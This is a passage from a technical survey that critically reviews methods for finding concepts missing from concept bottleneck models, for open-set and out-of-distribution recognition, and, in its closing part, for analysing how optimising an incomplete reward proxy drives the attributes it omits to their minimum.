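Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, try to supply the name as well. They train an ordinary bird classifier, but pull its image features towards those of CLIP, which places texts and images in one shared space. A phrase such as "bright yellow" then has a vector tᵢ that they can compare with v_c, the classifier's weights for species c. They approximate the weights by a sum of phrase vectors and keep whatever is left over:

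R_c = v_c − Σᵢ α_ci tᵢ

The coefficient α_ci says how much phrase i counts towards species c. If the residual R_c is close to zero, the listed phrases reproduce the classifier for that species. If it is large, part of the species' score comes from something that none of them covers. The search for missing concepts then works on the residual:

1. Compare R_c with every phrase in a large list and pick the one with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign.
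2. Subtract the best-fitting multiple of that phrase's vector from R_c, and take the phrase off the list.
3. Repeat until the squared length of R_c falls below a threshold.

A phrase with a similarity of 0.3 removes only 9% (0.3²) of the squared length, so the search may need many phrases to close a gap.

The full classifier, including the residual, identified 83.3% of the CUB birds correctly, against 79.9% for a standard network. Tan and colleagues also rebuilt it from random samples of a list of about 10,000 phrases written by a language model. A twentieth of the list gave 44.1% accuracy, a tenth gave 80.3% and a fifth gave 82.9%. This is impressive compression, but it casts doubt on the phrases as an explanation, because nobody chose them for their relevance. The version of CLIP in this experiment uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, and any 1,024 linearly independent vectors can be weighted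 and summed to produce any such vector, whatever the phrases mean. A small residual is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses the features the phrases describe.

Tan and colleagues began with the concepts of the label-free CBM and searched two longer lists for missing ones. For the yellow-breasted chat, a songbird, the first few results included "tree" from one list and "melodious song" from the other. Tan and colleagues suggest that the search returned more varied concepts because the vectors for visual phrases were not accurate enough, and that such results might inspire experts.

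A photograph has no sound, so the classifier can't be detecting a melodious song. More likely, the vector for that phrase points in roughly the same direction as the vectors for photographs of songbirds. "Tree" could describe something in the picture, but only the background. If the classifier relies on trees, it will do worse on chats photographed on a fence. Either phrase would close part of the gap, but an expert couldn't learn from either one what distinguishes the species.

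OpenCBM, a model by Tan and colleagues, allows a partial check. A user can subtract a word's direction from the weights of every species and see whether accuracy falls. When the researchers did this with the species' own names, accuracy fell for about 174 of the 200 species. For the other 26 or so, removing the name's direction did not make the classifier worse at recognising the species, so words and image features match only roughly. A fall in accuracy shows that the classifier was using that direction, but not what else lies along it.

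An automatic filter could screen out such words. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a method that extracts concepts from an image network, has a multimodal language model name each one from its highest-scoring images, and has language models rate the names. To get a high rating, a concept must be visible, help to separate the classes and avoid shortcuts such as the background. "Melodious song" and "tree" would probably both fail. This filtering makes sense when building a new model from the remaining concepts, but deleting "tree" from an explanation of an existing classifier could hide the classifier's reliance on trees. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) acknowledges that automatically discovered concepts can be spurious or irrelevant to an expert, but considers it useful to list a shortcut so that the expert can find and remove it.

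*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang and colleagues, 2024) first trains unnamed vectors to make up for the missing concepts, and only then converts them into concepts from a bank of candidates.

### Adapting to unlabelled data

OpenCBM explains a classifier on data like its training data. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, deal with what happens after the data change. Their method, CONDA, starts from a CBM built on a foundation model, a large network such as CLIP that has already learned from very broad data. The CBM's label predictor is linear, and it can fail on new data in three ways:

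- Noise or blur changes the concept scores, although the content of the image is the same.
- The content changes and the scores rightly change with it, but the label predictor still relies on old relationships, such as waterbirds appearing over water.
- The concept list is incomplete, so that no label predictor based on it can work on both the old and the new data.

By this definition, the melanoma example's concept list, which contains only "streaks", is incomplete for any model that has to work at both the training clinic and the third clinic, because the two clinics need opposite rules.

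CONDA has one step for each failure. It has no true labels for the new images, so it works from guesses, known as pseudo-labels. One guess comes from zero-shot prediction, in which CLIP or a similar model compares the image with a text such as "A photo of" followed by the class name. The other comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that the developers trained on the foundation model's features using the old data. CONDA adopts whichever guess is more confident, and then processes the images in batches:

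1. *Align the concept scores.* The developers keep the average and covariance of the old concept scores for each class. CONDA moves the concept vectors so that each new image's scores lie close to the old pattern for its guessed class and far from the patterns for other classes. A penalty discourages large moves.
2. *Adjust the label predictor.* CONDA refits the weights to the guessed labels, with a preference for using few concepts.
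3. *Add residual concepts.* CONDA trains a few new vectors, typically five, with a linear predictor of their own. The objective rewards agreement with the guessed labels and strong responses to a group of images, and discourages overlap with the existing concepts.

The two branches simply add up:

f(x) = WCφ(x) + b + W̃C̃φ(x) + b̃

Here φ(x) is the foundation model's representation of the image, C holds the original concept vectors, W and b belong to the original label predictor, and the symbols with tildes are their counterparts in the new branch. If the first step moves a concept vector, such as the one for "grass", to keep the label predictor working, that vector's score may no longer measure the named concept as well as before.

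Choi and colleagues tested CONDA on three kinds of CBM and five datasets whose test data differ from the training data. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C add mild corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to small photographs. Waterbirds shows landbirds on land and waterbirds on water during training, then reverses the pairing in the test. Metashift shows cats and dogs with their usual furniture and outdoor objects during training, and with shelves in the test. Camelyon17 consists of tissue slides, and its test slides come from a different hospital than its training slides. The table gives accuracy on the new data, averaged over the classes, before and after adaptation. "Learned concepts" refers to the method of Yeh and colleagues.

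| New data | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc CBM | Learned concepts | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% → 84.4% | 89.8% → 85.1% | 81.2% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5% → 53.9% | 72.3% → 70.8% | 52.2% → 54.8% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% → 60.7% | 45.0% → 61.1% | 46.2% → 62.7% |
| Metashift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% → 93.7% | 90.5% → 93.8% | 83.7% → 93.9% |
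| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% → 91.2% | 95.0% → 92.5% | 91.8% → 93.2% |

Accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It fell in the other three, where the unadapted model was already more accurate than both sources of pseudo-labels, so CONDA was training it on labels worse than its own predictions.

The largest gain, almost 29 points on Waterbirds, is less impressive than it looks. With two classes, chance gives 50%, but the unadapted post-hoc CBM got 32.0%. Reversing all its predictions would have given 68.0%, more than CONDA achieved, and, as at the third clinic, a few labelled images would be enough to show that they needed reversing. CONDA brought the model to about the level of the zero-shot predictor that supplied many of its guesses.

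When given the true labels instead of guesses, CONDA reached 95.4% on Waterbirds. Choi and colleagues present this as an upper bound, and it is a generous one because CONDA predicts the same images it has just adapted to. On CIFAR-100-C, CONDA with true labels reached 97.3%, far above the original model's 66.0% on clean images. Poor guesses can also lower accuracy. After the researchers added heavy noise to the Metashift images, zero-shot accuracy was 70.5%, and the first two steps of CONDA lowered the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%.

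### What the new concepts added

When the steps were tested separately, little of the improvement depended on finding new concepts. On corrupted images, aligning the scores worked better alone than combined with the other steps. When the background changed, adjusting only the label predictor did about as well as the full method, or better. Adding residual concepts to the other two steps raised average accuracy from 93.96% to 94.57% on Metashift and from 81.89% to 82.27% on CIFAR-10 images with three kinds of noise. Accuracy on the worst class rose a little more, by 1.5 to 2 points. The extra concepts mostly changed predictions the model had made with low confidence.

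The adjusted label predictor doesn't always rely on better evidence either. On Waterbirds, land-related concepts began to count towards "waterbird" after adaptation. Choi and colleagues correctly take this as a sign that the explanations now reflect the new data. But the model still depends on scenery, only in the opposite direction, and would go wrong again if the original scenery came back.

The residual concepts themselves look more promising. The original list for Waterbirds covered nature, colours and textures, but not parts of birds. Three of the five residual concepts were named "feathers", "wings" and "beak", the kind a person would add so that the model could ignore the background.

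To find these names, Choi and colleagues looked up "bird", "water" and "land" in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and collected related words. CLIP scored how well each word fitted each test image. They then gave each residual concept the word whose scores across the images had the highest cosine similarity to its own, if that similarity was above 0.8.

That rule is weaker than it sounds, because the formula in the paper doesn't subtract the averages first. In an invented example, a residual concept scores three images 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and CLIP scores "beak" 0.25, 0.20 and 0.30 on the same images. The two sets of scores put the images in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.95 because all the numbers are positive, so "beak" would easily pass the threshold.

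Every image in Waterbirds shows a bird, and all birds have feathers, wings and a beak, so the presence of these parts can't separate landbirds from waterbirds. A useful "beak" concept would have to track a finer detail, such as the beak's shape. Editing the beak in some images and checking how the score changes would be a stronger test of whether the name fits. Choi and colleagues tracked how naming and accuracy changed as they added residual concept vectors to one model. Concepts matched their names best with four vectors and accuracy was highest with five, which is weak evidence that the most useful vector isn't always the easiest to name.

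### Hiding a known concept

A cleaner way to test a discovery method is to hide a concept and see whether the method finds it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) looks for contradictions that a hidden concept creates among the named ones. In its example, someone describes places on Earth by their distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who goes underground can get closer to both at once, which makes no sense until the description includes depth.

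To detect such contradictions, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without labels, to describe another model's internal values through many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature j is in conflict with two named concepts r and l if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj S_lj)

where Z_rl is the similarity between the two concepts and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the feature. The calculation gives weight only to directions that affect the label.

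A test on telling gulls from terns used the concepts of white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. The first two tend to occur together, but a solid wing pattern tends to occur with white upperparts and without a gull-like shape. When the researchers hid the wing pattern, the conflict score for the other two concepts was higher than when they named all three. They got the same result with sarcastic headlines when they hid the strength of the sentiment. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.049 in both tasks. The researchers also chose concepts they knew to conflict, whereas a missing concept that is independent of the named ones creates no contradiction, however important it is. A high score is a sign that the list is incomplete, but it doesn't suggest what the missing concept is.

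Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, use a language model to suggest names and data to judge them. For medical notes, the procedure is:

1. The language model summarises each note in short phrases, such as "diabetes".
2. The method drops one concept from the current list. Using a random half of the notes, it finds the phrases that best predict the outcome once the remaining concepts are known.
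3. The language model turns those phrases into about ten yes/no questions. For example, "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" might become a question about any history of kidney disease.
4. The language model answers the questions for every note. The method picks a candidate and accepts or rejects it depending on how well it predicts outcomes in the other half of the notes, compared with the dropped concept.

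The third step can produce the kind of generalisation missing from the robot classifier's list, where someone had to generalise from triangles and squares to "pointed" and "flat".

To test recovery, Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and invented the outcome:

log-odds = 4 × unemployed + 4 × retired + 4 × alcohol − 4 × smoking + 5 × drugs

Each term is 1 if the note mentions or implies the fact and 0 otherwise. The language model had no information about what the outcome meant. With 400 notes, the method predicted the outcome as well as a CBM given the five true concepts. It also recovered the true concepts better than the competing methods, including one that repeatedly showed a language model the cases it had got wrong.

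A question counted as recovering a true concept if the answers to the two had a correlation above 0.5 in either direction, and Feng and colleagues checked by hand that the matches were closely related. "Has a history of smoking" can therefore match "smokes at present". The method returned several versions of the smoking question, which the researchers consider appropriate because the notes gave little basis for distinguishing them. Any version will do for predicting the outcome, but a doctor deciding what to advise would want to know which one is right.

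Other methods find the pattern first and name it afterwards. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder on texts, select the features that best predict an outcome, and have a language model describe each one. On data with known answers, their method's F1 score, which combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are returned, was at least 0.06 higher than that of earlier methods. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are particularly good at discovering unknown concepts but less effective for acting on known ones.

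In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) made the search harder by hiding the target among other real differences. They divided summaries of US Congress bills into two groups that differed in six topics. Within health, for instance, one group might contain bills on mental health while the other contained bills on the drug industry. The task was to recover the three differences in social policy. A lower ratio in the table means that those topics are rarer in one of the groups.

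| Method | F1, ratio 0.50 | F1, ratio 0.35 | F1, ratio 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.325 | 0.155 | 0.090 |
| Language model alone, with the topics | 0.410 | 0.178 | 0.080 |
| Sparse autoencoder, ordinary selection | 0.394 | 0.235 | 0.230 |
| Sparse autoencoder, comparison within topics | 0.533 | 0.605 | 0.534 |
| Random baseline | 0.248 | 0.299 | 0.228 |
| Best-case reference | 0.711 | 0.682 | 0.684 |

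When the target topics were rare, a language model that read sample texts did worse than the random baseline. The new method, which compares texts only within a topic and gives rare topics more weight, recovered much more. However, the researchers had specified which three topics to examine, though not what differed within them.

Xu and colleagues also built a case in which the differences reversed after 2011. Over the whole period they cancelled out, and only the method that let a feature's effect depend on the date recovered them. Pooling equal numbers of patients from the training clinic and the third clinic in the melanoma example would produce the same cancellation. Streaks would match the diagnosis in half the cases, so an ordinary search would discard them.

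### When more than one name fits

All these searches favour concepts that improve prediction, but good prediction doesn't guarantee a correct name. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) tests this by showing language models labelled examples of a hidden concept. The models' own classifications of new examples were substantially more accurate than classifications based on the concepts they stated, which tended to include extra requirements. Accuracy was much higher when the researchers supplied the right concept, so the models could apply the right definition but had trouble stating it.

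In its simplest form, the method of Feng and colleagues accepts a new concept in place of an old one with probability min(1, ratio), where the ratio compares how well the new and old concepts predict the held-out outcomes. If two concepts have the same value in every note, the data can't distinguish them, so the ratio is 1 and the method accepts every switch between them. How often each appears in the results then depends on how likely the language model is to suggest it. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges on the true concepts as the data grow, but they define the true concepts as those that predict best.

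More data of the same kind won't separate two factors that always occur together. On Waterbirds, each kind of bird always appears with the same scenery in the training images and with the opposite scenery in the test images. A factor that never varies is even harder to find. If all the photographs in a dataset come from one camera, searching that dataset won't identify "camera type" as a factor, though a new camera may cause errors at the next clinic.

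The candidate names also come from a vocabulary, even when it is very long. OpenCBM can return only phrases on its word lists, and CONDA's names for the Waterbirds concepts came from words linked to three starting words. A language model can write any question it likes, but Feng and colleagues warn that the phrases it extracts at the start may summarise a record incompletely. A detail missing from those phrases is unlikely to become a concept later. (A search for missing rubric criteria has the same limitation.)

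A new name can also be hard to use. Skirzyński and colleagues found that correcting automatically written concepts could lower accuracy.

Feng and colleagues tried their method on a real problem, predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Adding four concepts from clinical notes to the hospital's existing model raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.70), so the gain is uncertain. Four clinicians rated the concepts' relevance at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with at most 2.1 for concepts from the other methods. One concept was whether follow-up appointments had been scheduled, and the researchers suggest that the hospital could try to make sure they are. That might well help, but patients who leave with appointments may also be healthier or have more support at home, so the hospital would need a trial to find out whether the appointments themselves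 make a difference.

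## Objects outside the list: open-set recognition and vision-language models

Searches for a missing concept, like those of Choi and Feng and their colleagues, need a batch of new data. A classifier in use has to handle one image at a time, and some images show objects that aren't on its list. Ideally, it would reject these images as unknown, but a standard classifier can't.

### Why an unknown object gets a known name

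Most classifiers compute a score sₖ for every class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Softmax normalizes over only the listed classes, so their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. Suppose a classifier for cats, birds and people receives a photograph of a horse. It has learned that four legs distinguish cats from the other two, so the horse scores 4 for "cat", 1 for "bird" and 0 for "person" (these numbers are invented). The exponentials of the scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "cat" gets a probability of 54.6/58.3, or 94%.

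Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Low scores for every class might have indicated that the horse belonged to none of them, but softmax discards that information. Doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 would raise "cat" to 99.7%, so an image with an exaggerated distinguishing feature can get a more confident label than any real cat.

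Real networks also assign labels from their list to things that aren't on it. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested two networks trained on the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave the networks microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian floor decoration. ImageNet has no class for either, and the networks spread the pictures across many unrelated labels.

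### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first formally defined open-set recognition in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2012). Unlike closed-set recognition, where every class in the test also appears in training, open-set recognition allows new classes in the test, and the classifier must either name a known class or reject the input.

Their example is a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. It labels everything on one side of the boundary "dog", including a raccoon that lies far from any dog in the training set. They call the region far from known data open space, and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label there. Open space risk is the share of the "dog" region that lies in open space:

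R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space that it labels "dog", and S is a large ball containing both O and the training dogs. If the "dog" region has a volume of 100 and 60 of that is far from any training dog, the risk R_O is 0.6. Open-set recognition means minimising R_O plus a weighted measure of the errors on the training data. Without the second term, a classifier could lower R_O by hardly ever answering "dog".

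Scheirer and colleagues' own method adds a second flat boundary, so that "dog" covers a slab instead of half of the space. They also define a measure of how open a task is:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes) )

The target classes are the ones the system should recognise. Openness is 55% when there are three training classes, the same three classes are the targets, and the test contains 27 classes. It is zero when the numbers of training, target and test classes are equal.

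One remedy is to reject any image whose highest probability falls below a threshold. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helps somewhat but does not satisfy the formal definition of open-set recognition. The horse, at 94%, would pass most thresholds. Other detectors use the scores before softmax. These would catch the horse with scores of −6, −9 and −10 but not the one with 4, 1 and 0. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of all score-based methods, since none can detect an unknown object that produces confident scores.

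Adding a class for "anything else" works only if the developers can guess what other objects will appear. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It detected bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

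### Any words, but only the words supplied

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from vast numbers of captioned images and accept any words as class names, but at test time they compare the image only with the words the user supplies and choose the closest match. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show systematically that this makes them closed-set classifiers in practice.

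Researchers tested six models twice on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In the first test, the models chose from all 1,000 class names and were right 62% to 79% of the time. In the second, the researchers removed the correct name for each photograph, so every answer was wrong and the models could do well only by being less certain, which they often weren't. At a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first test, 42% to 54% of all accepted answers were errors from the second.

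Adding more words to the list did not solve this. When Miller and colleagues added related nouns, the models got worse at both naming known objects and flagging unknown ones. They also tried random strings such as "braxl" as decoys that an unknown object might match better than any real name. With 2,500 of these, one model's errors on unknown objects fell from 50,000 to 22,872, but its accuracy on known objects dropped from 76.8% to 68.4%.

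### OODConceptBench

A model may also fail when the right words are available. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced OODConceptBench, which pairs 30,752 images with 560 concept phrases. The phrases cover seven categories, including recent, fictional and culturally specific things, and fine textures. A model counts as recognising a concept if the similarity between the image and the phrase exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold separately for each model, so that only about 5% of ordinary images would exceed it for any of the phrases.

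All 37 models tested did worse on a harder subset of 14,285 images than on the full set. Average recognition fell from 67% to 42%, and the best model's fell from 79.8% to 59.6%.

| Release year | Models | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that newer models are not reliably better. The table supports that, but the yearly averages depend heavily on which models they chose. The 2023 group includes two small-scale models that recognised 1.3% and 25.1% of the full set. Without them, the 2023 averages would be 70.0% and 46.2%, much closer to the 2022 averages but still below them. The 2024 and 2025 groups each consist of variants from a single model family. Between 2024 and 2025, recognition fell in five of the seven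 categories on both sets. All 37 models compare one vector for the image with one for the text, so the results don't cover the conversational models that most people now use to ask about images.

The size of the drop is also hard to interpret because the researchers built the hard subset from images that a version of CLIP scored as dissimilar to their assigned phrases. Other models with similar training would be expected to do poorly on many of the same images. The selection may also have picked up mislabelled images, since the initial manual check removed unusable files but not ordinary web search errors. If a search for a rare textile returned a picture of something else, a low similarity score between the picture and the phrase would be correct, but the benchmark would count it as a failure.

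### Rejecting what the concepts can't describe

Concept-based models offer other signs that an object is unknown. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) used rejection to block leakage. A GlanceNet converts an image into named concept values and unnamed values, passes only the named ones to the label predictor, and redraws the image from both. Each class has a prototype, a typical set of values. The model rejects an image if its values lie too far from every prototype or if the redrawn version differs too much from the original. The researchers set both limits to include 95% of the training images.

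They tested it on a version of the odd-or-even digit task, training the concepts only on 4s and 5s and testing on the other eight digits. They measured leakage as twice the distance between the accuracy and 50%, so 0% leakage means guessing and 100% means perfect accuracy.

Leakage was about 28% in an ordinary CBM and about 2% in the GlanceNet. Without the rejection step, the GlanceNet's leakage rose to around 30%, so its other features did little to prevent leakage.

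The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test images, and the researchers gave each rejected image a random label. The 2% leakage must therefore come entirely from the 15% that it accepted, which implies leakage of roughly 13% among the accepted images. Rejection greatly reduced how often the model used leaked information, but didn't remove it from the concept values. Rejection was reasonable here, since the concepts "4" and "5" give no basis for calling a 7 odd.

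A second test used simple shapes whose position determined the label but wasn't among the concepts. Position barely varied in training but varied widely in the test. The ordinary CBM had 80% leakage, while the GlanceNet rejected almost every test image. So a detector can sometimes flag a change in an unlisted factor, at least when the factor takes values that never occurred in training.

### Partial activation

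The Concept Decomposition Model of Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the Unknown*, looks for missing concepts instead of strange values. It is part of an object detector, a system that finds objects in a picture and names them. For each region that might contain an object, the model splits the network's features into three parts:

- *Discriminative concepts* separate the known classes from each other, as the number of legs separates cats from people.
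- *Shared concepts* are attributes that several known classes have in common. A language model lists 100 of them, and the network learns 50 more without names.
- *Background concepts* describe the surroundings, so a region that they explain badly probably contains an object.

Lv and colleagues also use the example of a horse that a detector labels "cat" because of its four legs. Their explanation is that an unknown object can strongly activate the concepts that separate the known classes, but will usually activate only some of the shared concepts expected of any one class. They therefore correct the score for each known class j:

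S_known = S_class × ( Π ĉₖ )^(η/n)

S_class is the original probability, the product runs over the n shared concepts expected of class j, ĉₖ is the activation of concept k, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, the correction multiplies the probability by the geometric mean of the activations, so one missing concept can lower the result substantially.

Suppose "cat" requires four legs, fur and claws, and a horse activates them at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The geometric mean is 0.43, which lowers a "cat" probability of 0.94 to 0.41. For a real cat with all three at 0.9, the same probability falls only to 0.85. The model then computes a score for "unknown" by multiplying the stronger of the shared and background evidence for an object by one minus the highest corrected probability. If the shared evidence is stronger and equals 0.9 for both animals, the horse gets 0.53 for "unknown"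 and the cat 0.14, so the detector now labels the horse "unknown" and the cat "cat".

On a benchmark that starts with 20 known classes and adds others in stages, the correction reduced the number of unknown objects labeled as a known class from 6,264 to 3,648 in the first stage, and by 61% and 58% in the next two. Average precision on known classes hardly changed, so the correction rejected few real cats whose legs were out of view.

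The full system found 50.1% of the unknown objects in the first stage, compared with 42.9% for the best earlier method. Most of the improvement over the researchers' own baseline came from adding the shared concepts, which raised the share from 23.3% to 45.4%. The system also gave fewer false names than the earlier method, but this advantage was much smaller (3,648 against 3,823). On a second benchmark, where the unknown classes belonged to different broad groups from the known ones, the system found only 34.7% of the unknown objects, probably because fewer attributes carried over.

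An object passes the test if it has every concept expected of a known class, however much it differs otherwise. For example, a lynx would pass as a member of any class whose only expected concepts are four legs, fur and claws.

### Familiar objects with an unlisted difference

All these detectors flag what looks unfamiliar, so they can all miss a familiar-looking object whose correct label depends on a feature that isn't on the list. Experiments directly support part of this claim, and the rest is inference.

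There is evidence that detectors often miss differences that the network had no need to learn. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its internal features could be used to identify dogs as new. The AUC was 0.537, barely above chance. The network could learn to tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning any features that distinguish cats from dogs.

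*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) likewise reports that detectors relying on familiar features consistently miss anomalies caused by features that the network doesn't capture. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) found a partial remedy in *COSTARR*. Training gives some features weights so small that they hardly affect the label, and a detector does better when it also uses those features' values from before the weighting. This can help only if the network computes the feature.

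Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, made the unlisted classes as similar to the listed ones as possible. They held out a quarter of the classes in each dataset, so that listed and unlisted images showed the same kind of thing. For faces, the classes were expressions such as fear and surprise. The table gives the AUC for detecting the held-out classes, where 50% is chance.

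| Detector | Faces | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a classifier trained on the known labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Distance in features learned without labels | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Error in redrawing hidden parts of the image | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, a detector based on CLIP | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

Training a classifier on the labels helped, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of the known facial expressions, the classifier also accepted 88% of the unknown ones. CLIPN did well on cars and food, probably because captions on the web often name them. It did badly on faces, where a word like "angry" also appears with pictures of other things, such as a fist.

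Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about this failure. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the training objective depends only on x₁. The most compact representation z that still serves the objective satisfies I(x₂; z) = 0, so no detector that uses z can respond to x₂. Real networks don't compress this perfectly. For example, the CEM in the robot experiments kept information about unlisted foot types. The theorem therefore explains why detectors can miss features that the objective doesn't depend on, but it doesn't show that they always do.

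Ponde and colleagues give a smaller example with a known class. They averaged a network's activations over pictures of sleeping cats and measured how far new pictures departed from that average. Pictures of standing cats departed no further than other pictures of sleeping cats, though the same method clearly distinguished Turkish roads from Indian ones. If a label depended on whether the cat was asleep, this measure would not detect the difference, although another measure of the same activations might.

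In all of these experiments except the one with cats, the correct label was missing from the list. The harder case is when the label is on the list and only the deciding feature is missing, as with the colour in the melanoma example. That task has an openness of zero by Scheirer and colleagues' measure, because training and test use the same two diagnoses. None of the experiments above tests detectors in this situation, so the conclusions below are inferences, though for some detectors they follow from arithmetic.

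Half the lesions at the training clinic have streaks. If half the lesions at the third clinic are again melanomas, half will also have streaks, although streaks there indicate the opposite diagnosis. A detector that receives only the concept value therefore gets the same mix of inputs at both clinics and rejects the same share, even though the classifier is usually wrong at the third. A distance from prototypes or a test for missing concepts would fail in the same way as a confidence threshold if it used only that value. The entropy gate in MixCEM would stay open for the same reason.

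A detector that uses the whole image has a better chance, since it might pick up the colour. But lesions with streaks and without the decisive colour already made up 5% of the training set, so no single one would look new. The detector would have to compare batches of images to show that the combination had become more common.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic shift to include cases where the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the input distribution stays the same. In these cases, any score computed from the input alone has the same distribution as before, so only new labels can reveal the change.

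### What abstaining costs

*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) separates three mistakes that a system able to abstain can make: accepting an unknown object, giving a known object the wrong known name, and rejecting a known object. Suppose an object has a 40% probability of being unknown, 45% of being a cat and 15% of being a dog. Answering "cat" has a 55% chance of being wrong and rejecting has a 60% chance, so the system should answer "cat" if all errors are equally bad. If accepting an unknown object is three times as bad as either of the other errors, the expected loss is 3 × 0.40 + 0.15 = 1.35 for answering "cat" and 0.60 for rejecting, so the system should reject.

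This calculation requires a reliable probability that the object is unknown, which is hard to get from the detectors. Coverage, the share of cases in which the system gives an answer, can therefore drop severely. In Miller and colleagues' combined tests, the models had to discard at least 88% of their correct answers for 95% of the accepted answers to be correct.

Those tests had as many unlisted objects as listed ones, probably a higher share than in most applications. The best model accepted about 53% of the unlisted objects at the threshold that kept 95% of its correct answers. If one image in ten showed an unlisted object, about 93% of the accepted answers would be correct, not counting confusions between listed classes. The downside of abstaining therefore depends on how common unlisted objects are, which developers rarely know in advance.

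Rejection can also discard images that the classifier would have handled well. A new hospital's camera may make every picture look unfamiliar without changing any diagnosis. Li and colleagues tested a method that trains a network to be uncertain about a broad set of unrelated images. The network detected most new classes better, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes fell by more than ten percentage points. They argue that developers should first decide whether a system should cope with unfamiliar images or flag them, because training it for one can make it worse at the other.

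## Rewards that omit something people value: a theorem, a gridworld and a chatbot update

A classifier that lacks a relevant concept may mislabel a lesion, but the error doesn't change the lesion. A system trained to raise a score can, through its actions, change both what the score counts and what it leaves out. For example, a recommendation system trained to get clicks affects how much people click and how much misinformation they read.

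Optimisation also makes correlations less reliable. In the melanoma example, streaks could stand in for the unnamed colour as long as the two occurred together, and the classifier had no effect on whether they did. An optimiser often weakens the correlation between a measured quality and an unmeasured one, because giving up some of the unmeasured quality frees resources for the measured one. Training can therefore cause a distribution shift even when the hospital and camera stay the same.

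### Shared resources and an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes that people value. The designer gives the system a proxy, an objective that counts only J of them, with J < L. The model makes these assumptions:

- People want more of every attribute. The true value U is continuous and strictly increasing in each one.
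- The attributes compete for resources. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it counts.
- The system keeps changing the state until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

By Theorem 1, if the state converges to some s\*, then every attribute k that the proxy omits falls to its minimum, s\*ₖ = bₖ.

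The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum at s\*, lowering it slightly would reduce the cost and leave room to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then be higher than at s\*, so s\* can't be where the optimisation ends.

Suppose the true value is √a + √b and the proxy is √a. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and the budget is a + b ≤ 10. The system starts at (2, 2), with six units of the budget unused.

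| State (a, b) | What has happened | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Start | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| (8, 2) | Spare resources have gone to a | 2.83 | 4.24 |
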